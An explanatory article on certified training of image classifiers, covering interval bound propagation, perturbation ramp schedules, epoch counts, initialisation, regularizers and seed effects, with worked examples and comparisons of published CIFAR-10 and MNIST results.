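# How perturbation schedules, epoch counts, regularization and random seeds affect certified training results

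## What is certified training, and which choices in a training run are in question?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove how they behave when their input changes slightly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples.

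The best-known remedy, adversarial training, runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the resulting image. Networks trained this way resist known attacks well, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Proving that no attack can succeed is usually infeasible, because the running time of the best verifiers grows exponentially with the size of the network. Certified training produces networks for which the proof is feasible, but they are somewhat less accurate.

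Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off in *CTBENCH*, using a library that runs the main methods under common conditions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, ordinary training reached 91.27% accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training reached 88.67%, and the resulting model classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under a strong attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. MTL-IBP, a certified-training method, reached 78.82% accuracy on unaltered images, and the verifier proved 64.41% robust at the same perturbation size.

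A figure like 64.41% depends on both the method and the choices made by whoever runs the training. They decide how fast the perturbation grows, how many passes to make through the data, how heavily to penalise large weights, and which random seed to start from.

### What a certificate covers

A classifier f assigns every input x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. An L-infinity perturbation of radius ε may add to each input coordinate (each colour value of each pixel) any number between −ε and +ε, so the permitted inputs fill a box around x. The network is robust at x, whose true class is y, if

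f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every other class j and every x′ in the box.

Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 therefore allows all the values in an image to change at once, each by up to 2 in either direction.

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved the inequality above. An image without a certificate may still be robust, since the verifier may have run out of time or used bounds that were too loose. Attacks give an upper bound on the robust share. For the MTL-IBP network just mentioned, 67.69% of the test images withstood attack, so the robust share is between 64.41% and 67.69%. Some papers report the failure rate instead. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and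 colleagues, 2021) gives a "verified error" of 65.03% for its best CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, which is a certified accuracy of 34.97%.

### Interval bound propagation with numbers

Nearly all the methods rest on interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a layer that computes h = Wz + b, the rule is

h_low = W⁺ z_low + W⁻ z_high + b
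h_high = W⁺ z_high + W⁻ z_low + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, then applies to both ends of each interval.

This example uses a toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The hidden neurons compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, and here it is m = a − b − 0.5. At the input (0.6, 0.4), a = 1.0 and b = 0.2, so m = 0.3. The margin is positive, so the network classifies this input correctly.

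With a radius of 0.1, x₁ ranges over [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ over [0.3, 0.5]. IBP computes the interval [0.8, 1.2] for a and [0.0, 0.4] for b. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is negative, so IBP yields no certificate.

The network is in fact robust on this box. Both neurons stay active throughout it, so the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which never falls below 0.1. The IBP bound is loose because it treats a and b as if they could vary independently, although a reaches its minimum only when x₁ = 0.5 and b reaches its maximum only when x₁ = 0.7. At radius ε, the IBP lower bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε, so IBP can certify this input at any radius below 0.075, while the network is robust at any radius below 0.15.

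In a deep network, the slack accumulates from layer to layer. Certified training puts the bounds into the loss so that it can reduce this slack by moving the weights towards values that make the intervals nearly exact.

### The loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the margin of the right class shrinks. With two classes it equals log(1 + exp(−m)). A bound-based loss is the same penalty evaluated at the lower bounds of the margins. Because those bounds lie at or below any margin the box can produce,

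L_bound(x, y) ≥ the largest L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in the box.

Many recipes mix this with the clean loss, the penalty on the unperturbed input:

L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_bound.

In the toy network at radius 0.1, the clean loss is 0.554, the true worst-case loss is 0.644 and the bound-based loss is 0.744. An even mixture of the clean and bound-based losses gives 0.649, just above the true worst case. At κ = 0.6 the mixture is 0.630, which is below the true worst case, so it is no longer an upper bound on the loss over the box.

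*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traces the mixture to the early IBP work, where κ fell from 1 to 0 while the radius rose. Shi and colleagues did not use the mixture. Mao and colleagues keep κ constant at a value tuned between 0 and 0.3.

### The methods that recur

Plain IBP training, introduced in 2018, minimises the loss computed on interval bounds. In recent work, "IBP" usually means the improved version by Shi and colleagues, which adds its own weight initialisation, an extra regulariser during the early epochs, and batch normalisation (a layer that keeps the mean and spread of neuron values stable) before every ReLU.

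CROWN-IBP, from 2020, keeps the interval bounds for the inner layers but bounds the final outputs with linear functions, which gives tighter bounds. In its usual form, the tighter bounds only stabilize early training, and the loss gradually shifts to plain IBP bounds as the radius grows.

Both of these minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, at least after κ reaches zero. The other four minimise an approximation of the worst-case loss, which may fall below it.

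SABR first attacks the image with projected gradient descent (PGD) to find an input inside the box with nearly the highest loss, then applies IBP to a much smaller box around that input. PGD repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and clips it back into the original box. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also multiplies the interval after each ReLU by a constant, which is 0.8 in the recipe that Mao and colleagues follow.

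TAPS splits the network in two and uses IBP on the first part and a PGD attack on the second. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box instead of the full one.

MTL-IBP minimizes α times the IBP loss plus (1 − α) times the loss on an attacked input. The useful values of α vary widely between tasks. Mao and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.05 at small radii and between 0.4 and 0.6 at large ones.

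A surrogate loss does not weaken the final certificate, because the verifier checks the finished network and does not use the training loss. However, a low surrogate loss during training does not guarantee provable robustness. In practice, surrogate methods have given the better results, most clearly at small radii.

### One run from start to finish

Mao and colleagues' recipe for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is typical. It lasts 160 epochs, or passes through the training images. The radius is zero for the first epoch, rises over the next 80, and stays at its full value for the last 79, a schedule written as 1+80+79 in Shi and colleagues' notation.

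The run begins with initialisation, the random draw of the starting weights. Shi and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This keeps the average width of the intervals roughly constant from one layer to the next.

The warm-up comes next, which here is a single epoch on unperturbed images with the clean loss. MNIST recipes often omit it, and Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically over warm-ups of zero to five epochs.

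Over the next 80 epochs, called the ramp, the training radius rises from zero to its target while the learning rate (the optimiser's step size) stays at 0.0005. If the radius does not rise gradually, training tends to diverge or settle on a useless solution. The regulariser of Shi and colleagues also acts during the ramp, with a weight that shrinks to zero as the radius approaches its target.

The target phase fills the rest of the run. The target radius can differ from the radius used in the final test. For MNIST tests at 0.1, both Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues train at 0.2. During this phase, the recipe multiplies the learning rate by 0.2 at epochs 120 and 140, which lowers it to 0.0001 and then to 0.00002. Another choice is the strength of the L1 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding a term proportional to the sum of their absolute values.

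After training, researchers verify the network on the test images. Fast methods such as IBP or CROWN, a bounding method based on linear functions, settle the easy cases. A complete verifier handles the rest by splitting each hard case into smaller ones until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or reaches the time limit. The choice of verifier also affects the certified accuracy. For the published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list 51.35% with CROWN and 63.24% with complete verification.

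Researchers name these phases differently. Kaulen and colleagues use "warm-up" for the clean epochs alone and "ramp-up" for the rise of the radius. Mao and colleagues call the rise the "warmup phase", and Shi and colleagues use "warmup" for the clean epochs and the rise together. Under these definitions, the same 160-epoch run, with one clean epoch and an 80-epoch rise, has a warm-up of 1, 80 or 81 epochs.

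### Two shapes of ramp

Write t for the number of epochs since the ramp began, T for its length and E for the target radius. The linear ramp of the early IBP work is

ε(t) = E · t / T.

Most recent groups use a smoothed ramp, in which the radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. Shi and colleagues describe this shape in words and take the curve from a scheduler in auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for bounding neural networks. The formula below is one illustration that fits the description, and the curve in any group's code may differ from it:

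ε(t) = A · (exp(16t/T) − 1) / (exp(4) − 1), for t up to T/4
ε(t) = A + (E − A) · (t − T/4) / (3T/4), for t from T/4 to T

The number 16 is arbitrary and sets how sharply the first part bends. A is the radius at the quarter mark, and A = 0.0756 E makes the two parts join without a kink. For an 80-epoch ramp to 2/255, the two shapes give the following radii, in units of 1/255.

| Epoch of the ramp | Linear | Smoothed (illustration) |
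|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.151 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.767 |
| 60 | 1.500 | 1.384 |
| 80 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

On the smoothed curve, the radius stays below a tenth of its target for about 22 epochs, compared with 8 on the linear one. Two runs described as using "an 80-epoch ramp" can therefore spend considerably different amounts of training at very small radii. A different growth constant would change the first few rows of the table a lot and the later ones only slightly.

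### The five usual settings

Researchers mostly compare methods on three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for Tiny ImageNet. At a radius of 0.3, a pixel can change by almost a third of the whole range. The network is nearly always CNN7, a convolutional network with seven layers.

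The table lists the schedules Mao and colleagues used, written as warm-up + ramp + target phase, and the certified accuracy they obtained with plain IBP and with the best of the six methods.

| Setting | Epochs | Decay at epochs | IBP | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0+20+50 | 50, 60 | 98.26% | 98.52% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0+20+50 | 50, 60 | 93.80% | 93.95% (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1+80+79 | 120, 140 | 55.99% | 64.41% (MTL-IBP) |
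| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1+120+119 | 200, 220 | 35.28% | 35.41% (MTL-IBP) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1+80+79 | 120, 140 | 19.82% | 27.73% (MTL-IBP) |

The gap between plain IBP and the best method is about eight points in two settings and less than 0.3 points in the other three. In those three, a modest effect from the schedule, the regularisation or the seed could change how the methods rank.

### What a seed controls

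A seed is the number that starts a program's pseudo-random generator. In certified training, it determines the initial weights, how the training images are shuffled into batches, and, for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the random flips and crops used to augment each image. For SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, it also determines the random points from which the attacks start.

The number of sources of randomness therefore varies with the task and the method. An IBP run on MNIST, where Mao and colleagues use no augmentation, depends on the seed only through the initial weights and the batch order. An MTL-IBP run on CIFAR-10 depends on the seed in all four ways. A different seed typically changes certified accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

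Kaulen and colleagues point out that training on graphics processors is non-deterministic, so two runs with the same seed can end with noticeably different results.

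## Why does training on bounds need a gradual increase of the radius?

With random starting weights, interval bounds widen so quickly from layer to layer that a loss computed at the full radius carries almost no information about the classes. Training therefore starts at a much smaller radius, where the bounds are still usable, and increases it gradually. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) states the underlying assumption that weights making a network robust at a small radius are a good starting point for a larger one. Shi and colleagues see the gradual increase as a slow way of finding better initial weights, and they tried to supply such weights directly.

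### How intervals widen at initialisation

Write Δᵢ for the width of a neuron's interval before the ReLU in layer i, and δᵢ for the width after it. Subtracting the two IBP formulas gives

Δᵢ = |Wᵢ| δᵢ₋₁

where |Wᵢ| holds the absolute values of the weights. Positive and negative weights both add width, so nothing cancels. With n inputs per neuron, the layer multiplies the average width by n · E|Wᵢ|, where E denotes the average over random draws.

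The ReLU then halves the average width. The starting weights are symmetric about zero, so an interval [l, u] is as likely as its mirror image [−u, −l]. After the ReLU, the widths of these two intervals always add up to u − l, which makes their average half the original width. The growth from one layer to the next is therefore

E(Δᵢ) / E(Δᵢ₋₁) = (n/2) · E|Wᵢ|.

Kaiming initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2/n). A normal variable with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), so E|W| = 2/√(πn) and the growth factor is √(n/π).

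A convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters and 128 input channels has n = 1152 inputs per neuron and widens the bounds by a factor of about 19. Five such layers multiply the width by about 2.6 million. CNN7's layers range from 27 inputs per neuron at the start to 32,768 in the hidden fully connected layer, where the factor is 102. Multiplying the factors that Shi and colleagues list for CNN7's hidden layers gives roughly 20 million.

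Kaiming initialization scales the weights to keep activations steady in ordinary training, where each neuron sums n terms with random signs and the sum grows only as √n. The widths of the bounds add up without cancelling, so their sum grows as n and the same weights are too large for them by a factor of order √n.

If the intervals grow by a factor of 2.6 million through the network and the radius is 2/255, the final intervals extend about 20,000 to either side of their centres, while the actual scores differ by about one. The lower bound on the margin is then near −20,000 for every image, so the loss is near 20,000, compared with 0.69 for assigning equal probability to two classes.

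The gradient of such a loss does little to improve classification. The slope of the penalty is almost exactly −1 for every image, so correctly and incorrectly classified images count equally. Nearly all the gradient comes from the width of the intervals, which the optimiser can reduce by shrinking weights without learning anything about the classes.

A radius of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ would keep the intervals to about one unit on either side. A linear 80-epoch ramp to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images, passes that value within its first two batches. The ramp therefore works only if the optimiser narrows the intervals while the radius grows. This is one argument for the smoothed ramp, which starts more slowly.

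### Starting weights that keep the width constant

Shi and colleagues arrived at their standard deviation of √(2π)/n by setting the growth factor to one:

(n/2) · σ · √(2/π) = 1.

For n = 1152, σ is 0.0022, compared with 0.042 under Kaiming initialisation. The weights are about 19 times smaller, so ordinary signals shrink by about that factor in each layer. Shi and colleagues suspect that this hurts training early in the ramp, when the radius is tiny and the task is close to ordinary training.

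On its own, the new initialisation did not help. In 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, average certified accuracy was 32.99% with the default weights and 32.37% with the new ones. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, because it divides each neuron's values by their standard deviation over the batch, which cancels any constant factor in the weights. Shrinking all the weights in a layer should therefore change the normalised bounds very little at the first step.

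Shi and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation can weaken the effect, but they still measured a difference once training had begun. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the total growth in width was 16.29 with the default weights and 11.56 with theirs. If these are natural logarithms, the bounds were about 110 times tighter with their weights. This may be because an optimiser step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more, so their intervals can narrow faster.

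### The two regularizers

The tightness regularizer of Shi and colleagues continues during the ramp what the initialisation does at the start. For m hidden layers it is

L_tightness = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ max(0, τ − mean(Δ₀)/mean(Δᵢ))

with τ = 0.5 and the means taken over the current batch. A layer incurs no penalty while its average interval is at most twice as wide as the input interval. At ten times the input width, its term (before the division by m) is 0.8, and at a million times it is practically 1. The penalty is thus almost flat where the bounds have exploded and gives the optimiser little to follow there. This would explain why the initialisation is more useful in combination: with both regularizers already in place, adding it raised certified accuracy from 33.66% to 34.42%.

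The balance regularizer concerns the states of the neurons. A neuron is active on an image if its whole interval lies above zero, inactive if the whole interval lies below zero, and unstable if the interval contains zero. Let c be the centre of a neuron's interval before the ReLU. For each layer, Shi and colleagues compute

α = (sum of c over active neurons) / (−sum of c over inactive neurons)

and a similar ratio β, which compares how much the two groups contribute to the variance of c. The penalty is zero while both ratios lie between 0.5 and 2, and it grows as one group comes to dominate. It applies only in layers that have at least one active and one inactive neuron, which rules out the very start of training, when almost all neurons are unstable.

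Batch normalisation supports both regularizers. It centres the values around zero, which makes it harder for most neurons in a layer to drift below zero at once. It also fixes their scale, so the network can't lower the tightness penalty just by making all its outputs small. These changes let Shi and colleagues train in 160 epochs, where earlier recipes had used 2,000 or more.

### How training fails

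IBP training tends to switch neurons off, because an inactive neuron outputs zero and adds no width to the next layer. In the toy network from the previous section, at radius 0.1, the second hidden neuron, b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has the interval [0.0, 0.4], and the lower bound on the margin is −0.1. Subtracting 0.4 inside that ReLU makes b zero throughout the box, which raises the lower bound to 0.3 and reduces the bound-based loss from 0.744 to 0.554. The certificate now succeeds, but the network no longer uses the difference between the two inputs on this example.

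If the same neuron is inactive for every training image, no gradient reaches its incoming weights and it usually stays off. The network has then lost part of its capacity for good. Shi and colleagues found more inactive neurons after a shorter ramp. They also switched the two parts of batch normalisation on and off in 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with their initialisation and regularizers in use:

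| Centring | Scaling | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 7.4% | 90.6% | 30.09% |
| yes | no | 13.5% | 84.7% | 31.93% |
| no | yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 32.22% |
| yes | yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 34.42% |

In the table, certified accuracy rises as the share of inactive neurons falls. This correlation does not prove that inactive neurons caused the lower accuracy, since batch normalisation also makes ordinary training easier. Three quarters of the neurons are inactive even in the best of these networks, so a classifier can work with a large share of inactive neurons.

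In the extreme case, the whole network becomes nearly constant. A constant classifier is perfectly robust because no perturbation changes its output. With ten equally common classes, its loss is log 10, or about 2.3, at any radius. This is far below a loss in the thousands, so an optimiser that starts from exploded bounds can easily end up with a nearly constant network.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) produced this collapse on purpose. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with IBP but added a fixed amount to both sides of every interval before each ReLU. Certified accuracy averaged 85.4% over four seeds with 0.01 added, 73.4% with 2, 45.4% with 3 and 13.4% with 5. Runs that collapsed completely ended at 11.3%, about the share of the most common digit. With 3 added, the standard deviation between seeds was 12.2 points,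 compared with 0.5 at the lowest setting, which suggests that some runs had failed and others had not. This is fairly direct evidence that wide intervals alone can ruin training. It also means that results can vary much more between seeds when a recipe is close to collapse than when it is safely away from it.

### What the shape of the loss adds

In most experiments, tighter bounds make training worse, although they should make it easier if loose bounds cause the trouble. Jovanović and colleagues point out that this must be an optimisation problem, because if one bounding method is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for it certify at least as many images. Gradient descent evidently fails to find those weights.

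Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of smoothness. They compared IBP with CAP, an older method that bounds every neuron by linear functions, and with CROWN-IBP without its usual shift to interval bounds. All three used the same linear ramp on CIFAR-10, which raised the radius to 8/255 between epochs 10 and 130. IBP started with the highest loss (1.64, compared with 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for CAP) but finished with the best certified accuracy, 26.81%, compared with 26.09% for CAP and 24.18% for CROWN-IBP. During the ramp, the loss of the two tighter methods varied much more along the gradient direction, and their gradients changed more from one step to the next. These measurements are better evidence than the final accuracies, because the gap between IBP and CAP is small enough for a change of seed to matter.

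They also derived a bound on how much a step taken at the current radius reduces the loss at the target radius E:

L_E(after) ≤ L_E(before) · (1 − (μ/2) · cos²φ / ‖Hu‖).

Here φ is the angle between the gradients at the two radii, ‖Hu‖ measures how sharply the target loss curves along the step, and μ is a positive constant that reflects how steep the loss is relative to its value. A step helps most when the two gradients point the same way and the target loss is smooth. By this formula, epochs at a tiny radius contribute little if their gradients point in a different direction from the gradient at the target radius, so a longer ramp is not necessarily better.

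Lee and colleagues conclude that the tighter methods overfit to small radii, reaching a low loss early and then failing to move far enough through the rough loss surface as the radius grows. If so, extra epochs at small radii would do little for these methods and might even hurt. This would also help explain why CROWN-IBP usually shifts to interval bounds during the ramp. Lee and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 in which certified accuracy was 33.06% with the shift and 26.66% without it. At 2/255, accuracy was lower with the shift (47.74%) than without it (53.78%), which fits the idea that tightness matters more when the radius is small.

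Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory of Lee and colleagues assumes bounds that change smoothly with the weights, whereas several of the tight methods produce bounds that jump. CROWN, for example, uses one of two lower bounds for an unstable neuron, depending on which side of zero the neuron's interval extends further. In a three-layer example, moving one weight past zero makes the output bound jump from 1 to 0, and this jump can't be predicted from the gradient before it.

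They call this property discontinuity. They also define sensitivity, the degree of the formula that links the output bound to a small step in the first layer's weights. For IBP the degree is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear in the step size. For CROWN and CAP the degree can grow exponentially with depth, which creates many local optima. The results below are for small convolutional networks on MNIST at radius 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. They include hBox, a hybrid that is provably tighter than IBP.

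| Bounds used in training | Continuous | Sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, no shift | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| CROWN | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |
| CAP (DeepZ) | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |

The pattern held across different initialisations, optimisers and learning rates. In at least one exception, CROWN-IBP without the shift slightly beat IBP (41.1% to 40.4%) with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

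Jovanović and colleagues did not test schedules, but their account implies that a slower ramp would spread the jumps over more steps without removing them. The jumps occur where a neuron's interval crosses a threshold, and a growing radius pushes neurons across such thresholds. IBP has no jumps, so neither loss-surface account explains why plain IBP needs a ramp. The widening of the intervals and the loss of neurons remain the better explanation for that. The two loss-surface accounts do suggest that a ramp tuned for one kind of bound may work badly for another.

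### What the convergence theorem settles

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that, under narrow conditions, IBP training can succeed without a ramp, with the radius at its full value throughout. The network has two layers and separates two classes. Only the first layer is trained, starting from standard normal weights, by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. No input in the box around one training image may be parallel, as a vector, to an input in the box around another.

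Under these assumptions, if the radius is small enough and the hidden layer wide enough, training reaches zero certified error on the training set with high probability. The proof requires the weights to reach a solution before they move far from their starting values. The time available for this grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of hidden neurons. But the bound on the initial IBP loss contains a term proportional to ε√m that is absent in ordinary training. Above a certain radius, this term cancels the benefit of the extra width, and the proof fails for networks of any size.

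The permitted radius is far below anything used in practice. One of its upper limits is printed as scaling with 1/(d^2.5 · N³) for N training images with d pixels each, but the inequality in the proof gives N⁴ instead of N³. For the MNIST images of the digits 2 and 5, the N³ version, which allows the larger radius, is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, leaving out unspecified constants and a factor that depends on the data.

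Wang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on those two digits for 70 epochs at a fixed radius. At a radius of 0.04, the training error stayed well above zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii it was close to 50%, the rate for random guessing. They did not report runs with a ramp, so it is unclear how much of the failure a ramp would have prevented.

The theorem does not include the length of the ramp as a variable. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training may well succeed where they do not hold. The theorem also does not cover accuracy on new images. Wang and colleagues leave deeper networks and the scheduling of the radius to future work, and the 80- and 120-epoch ramps in current recipes are based on experiments.

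## How much do the ramp and the number of epochs change certified accuracy?

Plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 gains about three points of certified accuracy when training goes from 70 to 160 epochs with a ramp four times as long. This is twice the gain from Shi and colleagues' initialisation and regularizers on the longer schedule. A ramp that is too short for the network can make training fail altogether. There is little evidence that training for thousands of epochs adds much more, and few experiments change only one part of the schedule at a time.

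### The long ramps of the early recipes

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made IBP competitive with much slower methods, partly through a schedule that kept training from diverging. They say the radius must rise gradually, based on an ablation whose figures are not in the main text. They also lower κ, the weight of the clean loss, from 1 to 1/2 during training. Their best networks reached 91.95% certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 and 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

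Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP and described this schedule in detail in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Two of them had also worked on the IBP paper, and they used the same code. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 3,200 epochs, with 320 clean epochs, 1,600 for the ramp and 1,280 at the full radius. On MNIST, it lasts 100 epochs, with a ramp of 10,000 optimiser steps, or about 17 epochs.

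*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) gives the length of the same CIFAR-10 ramp as 150 epochs. Neither paper explains the difference. The 1,600 figure more likely describes the published results, given the shared authors and code.

Shi and colleagues estimate that training for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes about 45 GPU-hours with IBP and 101 with CROWN-IBP, compared with 2.4 for a 160-epoch IBP run. These long training times are probably one reason why so few schedule experiments exist at the original lengths.

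### Schedules side by side

The table gives the main schedules in epochs and adds the length of each ramp in optimiser steps. It includes the CROWN-IBP variant that Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. This variant uses loss fusion, which avoids computation that grows in proportion to the number of classes. Its row comes from Shi and colleagues, who do not list its decay points or batch size.

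| Paper | Data | Warm-up | Ramp | Total | Decay at epoch | Batch size | Steps in ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST | 3 | 17 | 100 | 25, 42 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues (CROWN-IBP, trained at 0.4) | MNIST | 10 | 50 | 200 | 130, 190 | 256 | 11,700 |
| Shi and colleagues | MNIST | 0 | 20 | 70 | 50, 60 | 256 | 4,700 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 320 | 1,600 | 3,200 | before 2,600 | over 1,024 | under 78,000 |
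| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 320 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 2,600, 3,040 | 1,024 | 78,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 900 with ramp | see left | 2,000 | – | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues, short | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 20 | 70 | 50, 60 | 128 | 7,800 |
| Shi and colleagues, long | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 80 | 160 | 120, 140 | 128 | 31,000 |
| Mao and colleagues, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 80 | 160 | 120, 140 | 128 | 31,000 |
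| Mao and colleagues, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 120 | 240 | 200, 220 | 128 | 47,000 |

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues use the same 70-epoch MNIST schedule as Shi and colleagues. The paper gives 8/255 as the perturbation radius for both CIFAR-10 schedules, but the 160-epoch schedule is for 2/255. They apply these schedules to all six methods they compare, including SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP.

Counting in epochs can exaggerate or even reverse the differences between these recipes. The 1,600-epoch ramp is 20 times as long as the 80-epoch one in epochs but only 2.5 times as long in optimiser steps, because its batches hold eight times as many images. On MNIST, the 17-epoch ramp of Gowal and colleagues has twice as many steps as the 20-epoch ramp of Shi and colleagues.

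If a ramp works by giving the optimiser time to narrow the intervals before the radius grows further, the number of steps is a better measure of how gradual it is than the number of epochs. The epoch count still matters because it determines how often the network trains on each image, and so how much it can overfit.

### Ramps that are too short

Morawiecki and colleagues looked for settings in which IBP fails. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.4, increasing the radius 2.5 times faster than in the original recipe, and plain IBP did not converge. When they added a penalty on the squared width of the intervals in every layer, training succeeded with the same ramp. In the failed run, the hidden intervals never stabilized, which fits the previous section's explanation of short-ramp failures.

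Training could also go wrong with the original ramp. When they used it to train the large network on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, natural accuracy soon reached about 80%, but verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. They report that the ramp lasts 150 epochs, so the radius was probably still rising during much of this time. The result therefore shows a long stall but doesn't show how the run would have ended.

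The added penalty lowered verified error quickly, but this early advantage did not always last. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, verified error at 8/255 was 20 points lower than with IBP after 50 epochs and about 10 points lower after 100. By the end of training, the penalty still lowered the small network's error by 6.9 points but raised the large network's by 6.8. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that the large networks overfit because the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule suited plain IBP.

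Their absolute figures may not be comparable with those in other papers. With the penalty, their smallest network has a certified accuracy of 39.88% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the best of six newer methods in *CTBENCH* reached 35.41% with a much larger network. Other researchers would probably not have ignored such a large improvement for years, so a difference in set-up seems a more likely explanation. The contrast between converging and failing runs depends less on such details.

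Zhang and colleagues varied the ramp more systematically, comparing IBP with CROWN-IBP on eight medium-sized networks per dataset. They used ramps of 10, 15, 30 and 60 epochs for MNIST at 0.3, and 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They plotted the best, median and worst verified error for three settings of κ: fixed at 0, falling from 1 to 0.5, and falling from 1 to 0.

With κ at zero and a short ramp, IBP did not converge reliably on all the networks. With the other two κ settings, CROWN-IBP had lower errors than IBP at every ramp length. The paper attributes this to CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds early in training, which keep the loss in a useful range. It shows these results only as plots, so the effect of each extra epoch is hard to quantify.

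During the ramp in this experiment, κ falls as the radius grows, and CROWN-IBP also shifts from its tighter bounds to interval bounds. Doubling the length of the ramp therefore halves the speed of all these changes. Only the IBP runs with κ at zero change the radius alone, and those are the runs that failed on short ramps. This supports the view that how fast the radius grows matters in itself.

There is no fixed length below which a ramp fails. Shi and colleagues trained plain IBP on MNIST at 0.4 with a ramp of about 4,700 steps and reached 87.97% certified accuracy on average. If Morawiecki and colleagues started from the 10,000-step ramp, the ramp in their failed run had about 4,000 steps, nearly as many. The successful runs differed from the failed one in using batch normalisation, a smoothed ramp, a larger network and half the learning rate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues also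 trained IBP without batch normalisation on a 20-epoch ramp, shorter than any that Zhang and colleagues tried. Five runs ended close together at about 30%.

### From 70 to 160 epochs

Shi and colleagues give the clearest numbers on schedule length. They trained the same CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 on two schedules, 1+20+49 and 1+80+79. The table gives the average certified accuracy of CNN7 over five runs, verified with interval bounds.

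| Training | 70 epochs | 160 epochs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no batch normalisation | 29.82% | 30.57% | 0.75 |
| Plain IBP, normalisation after convolutions only | 28.88% | 30.79% | 1.91 |
| Plain IBP, normalisation after every layer | 30.12% | 32.99% | 2.87 |
| The same with the new initialisation | 30.40% | 32.37% | 1.97 |
| The same with both regularizers, default initialisation | 30.71% | 33.66% | 2.95 |
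| Full recipe of Shi and colleagues | 31.19% | 34.42% | 3.23 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, normalisation after every layer | 28.71% | 30.33% | 1.62 |

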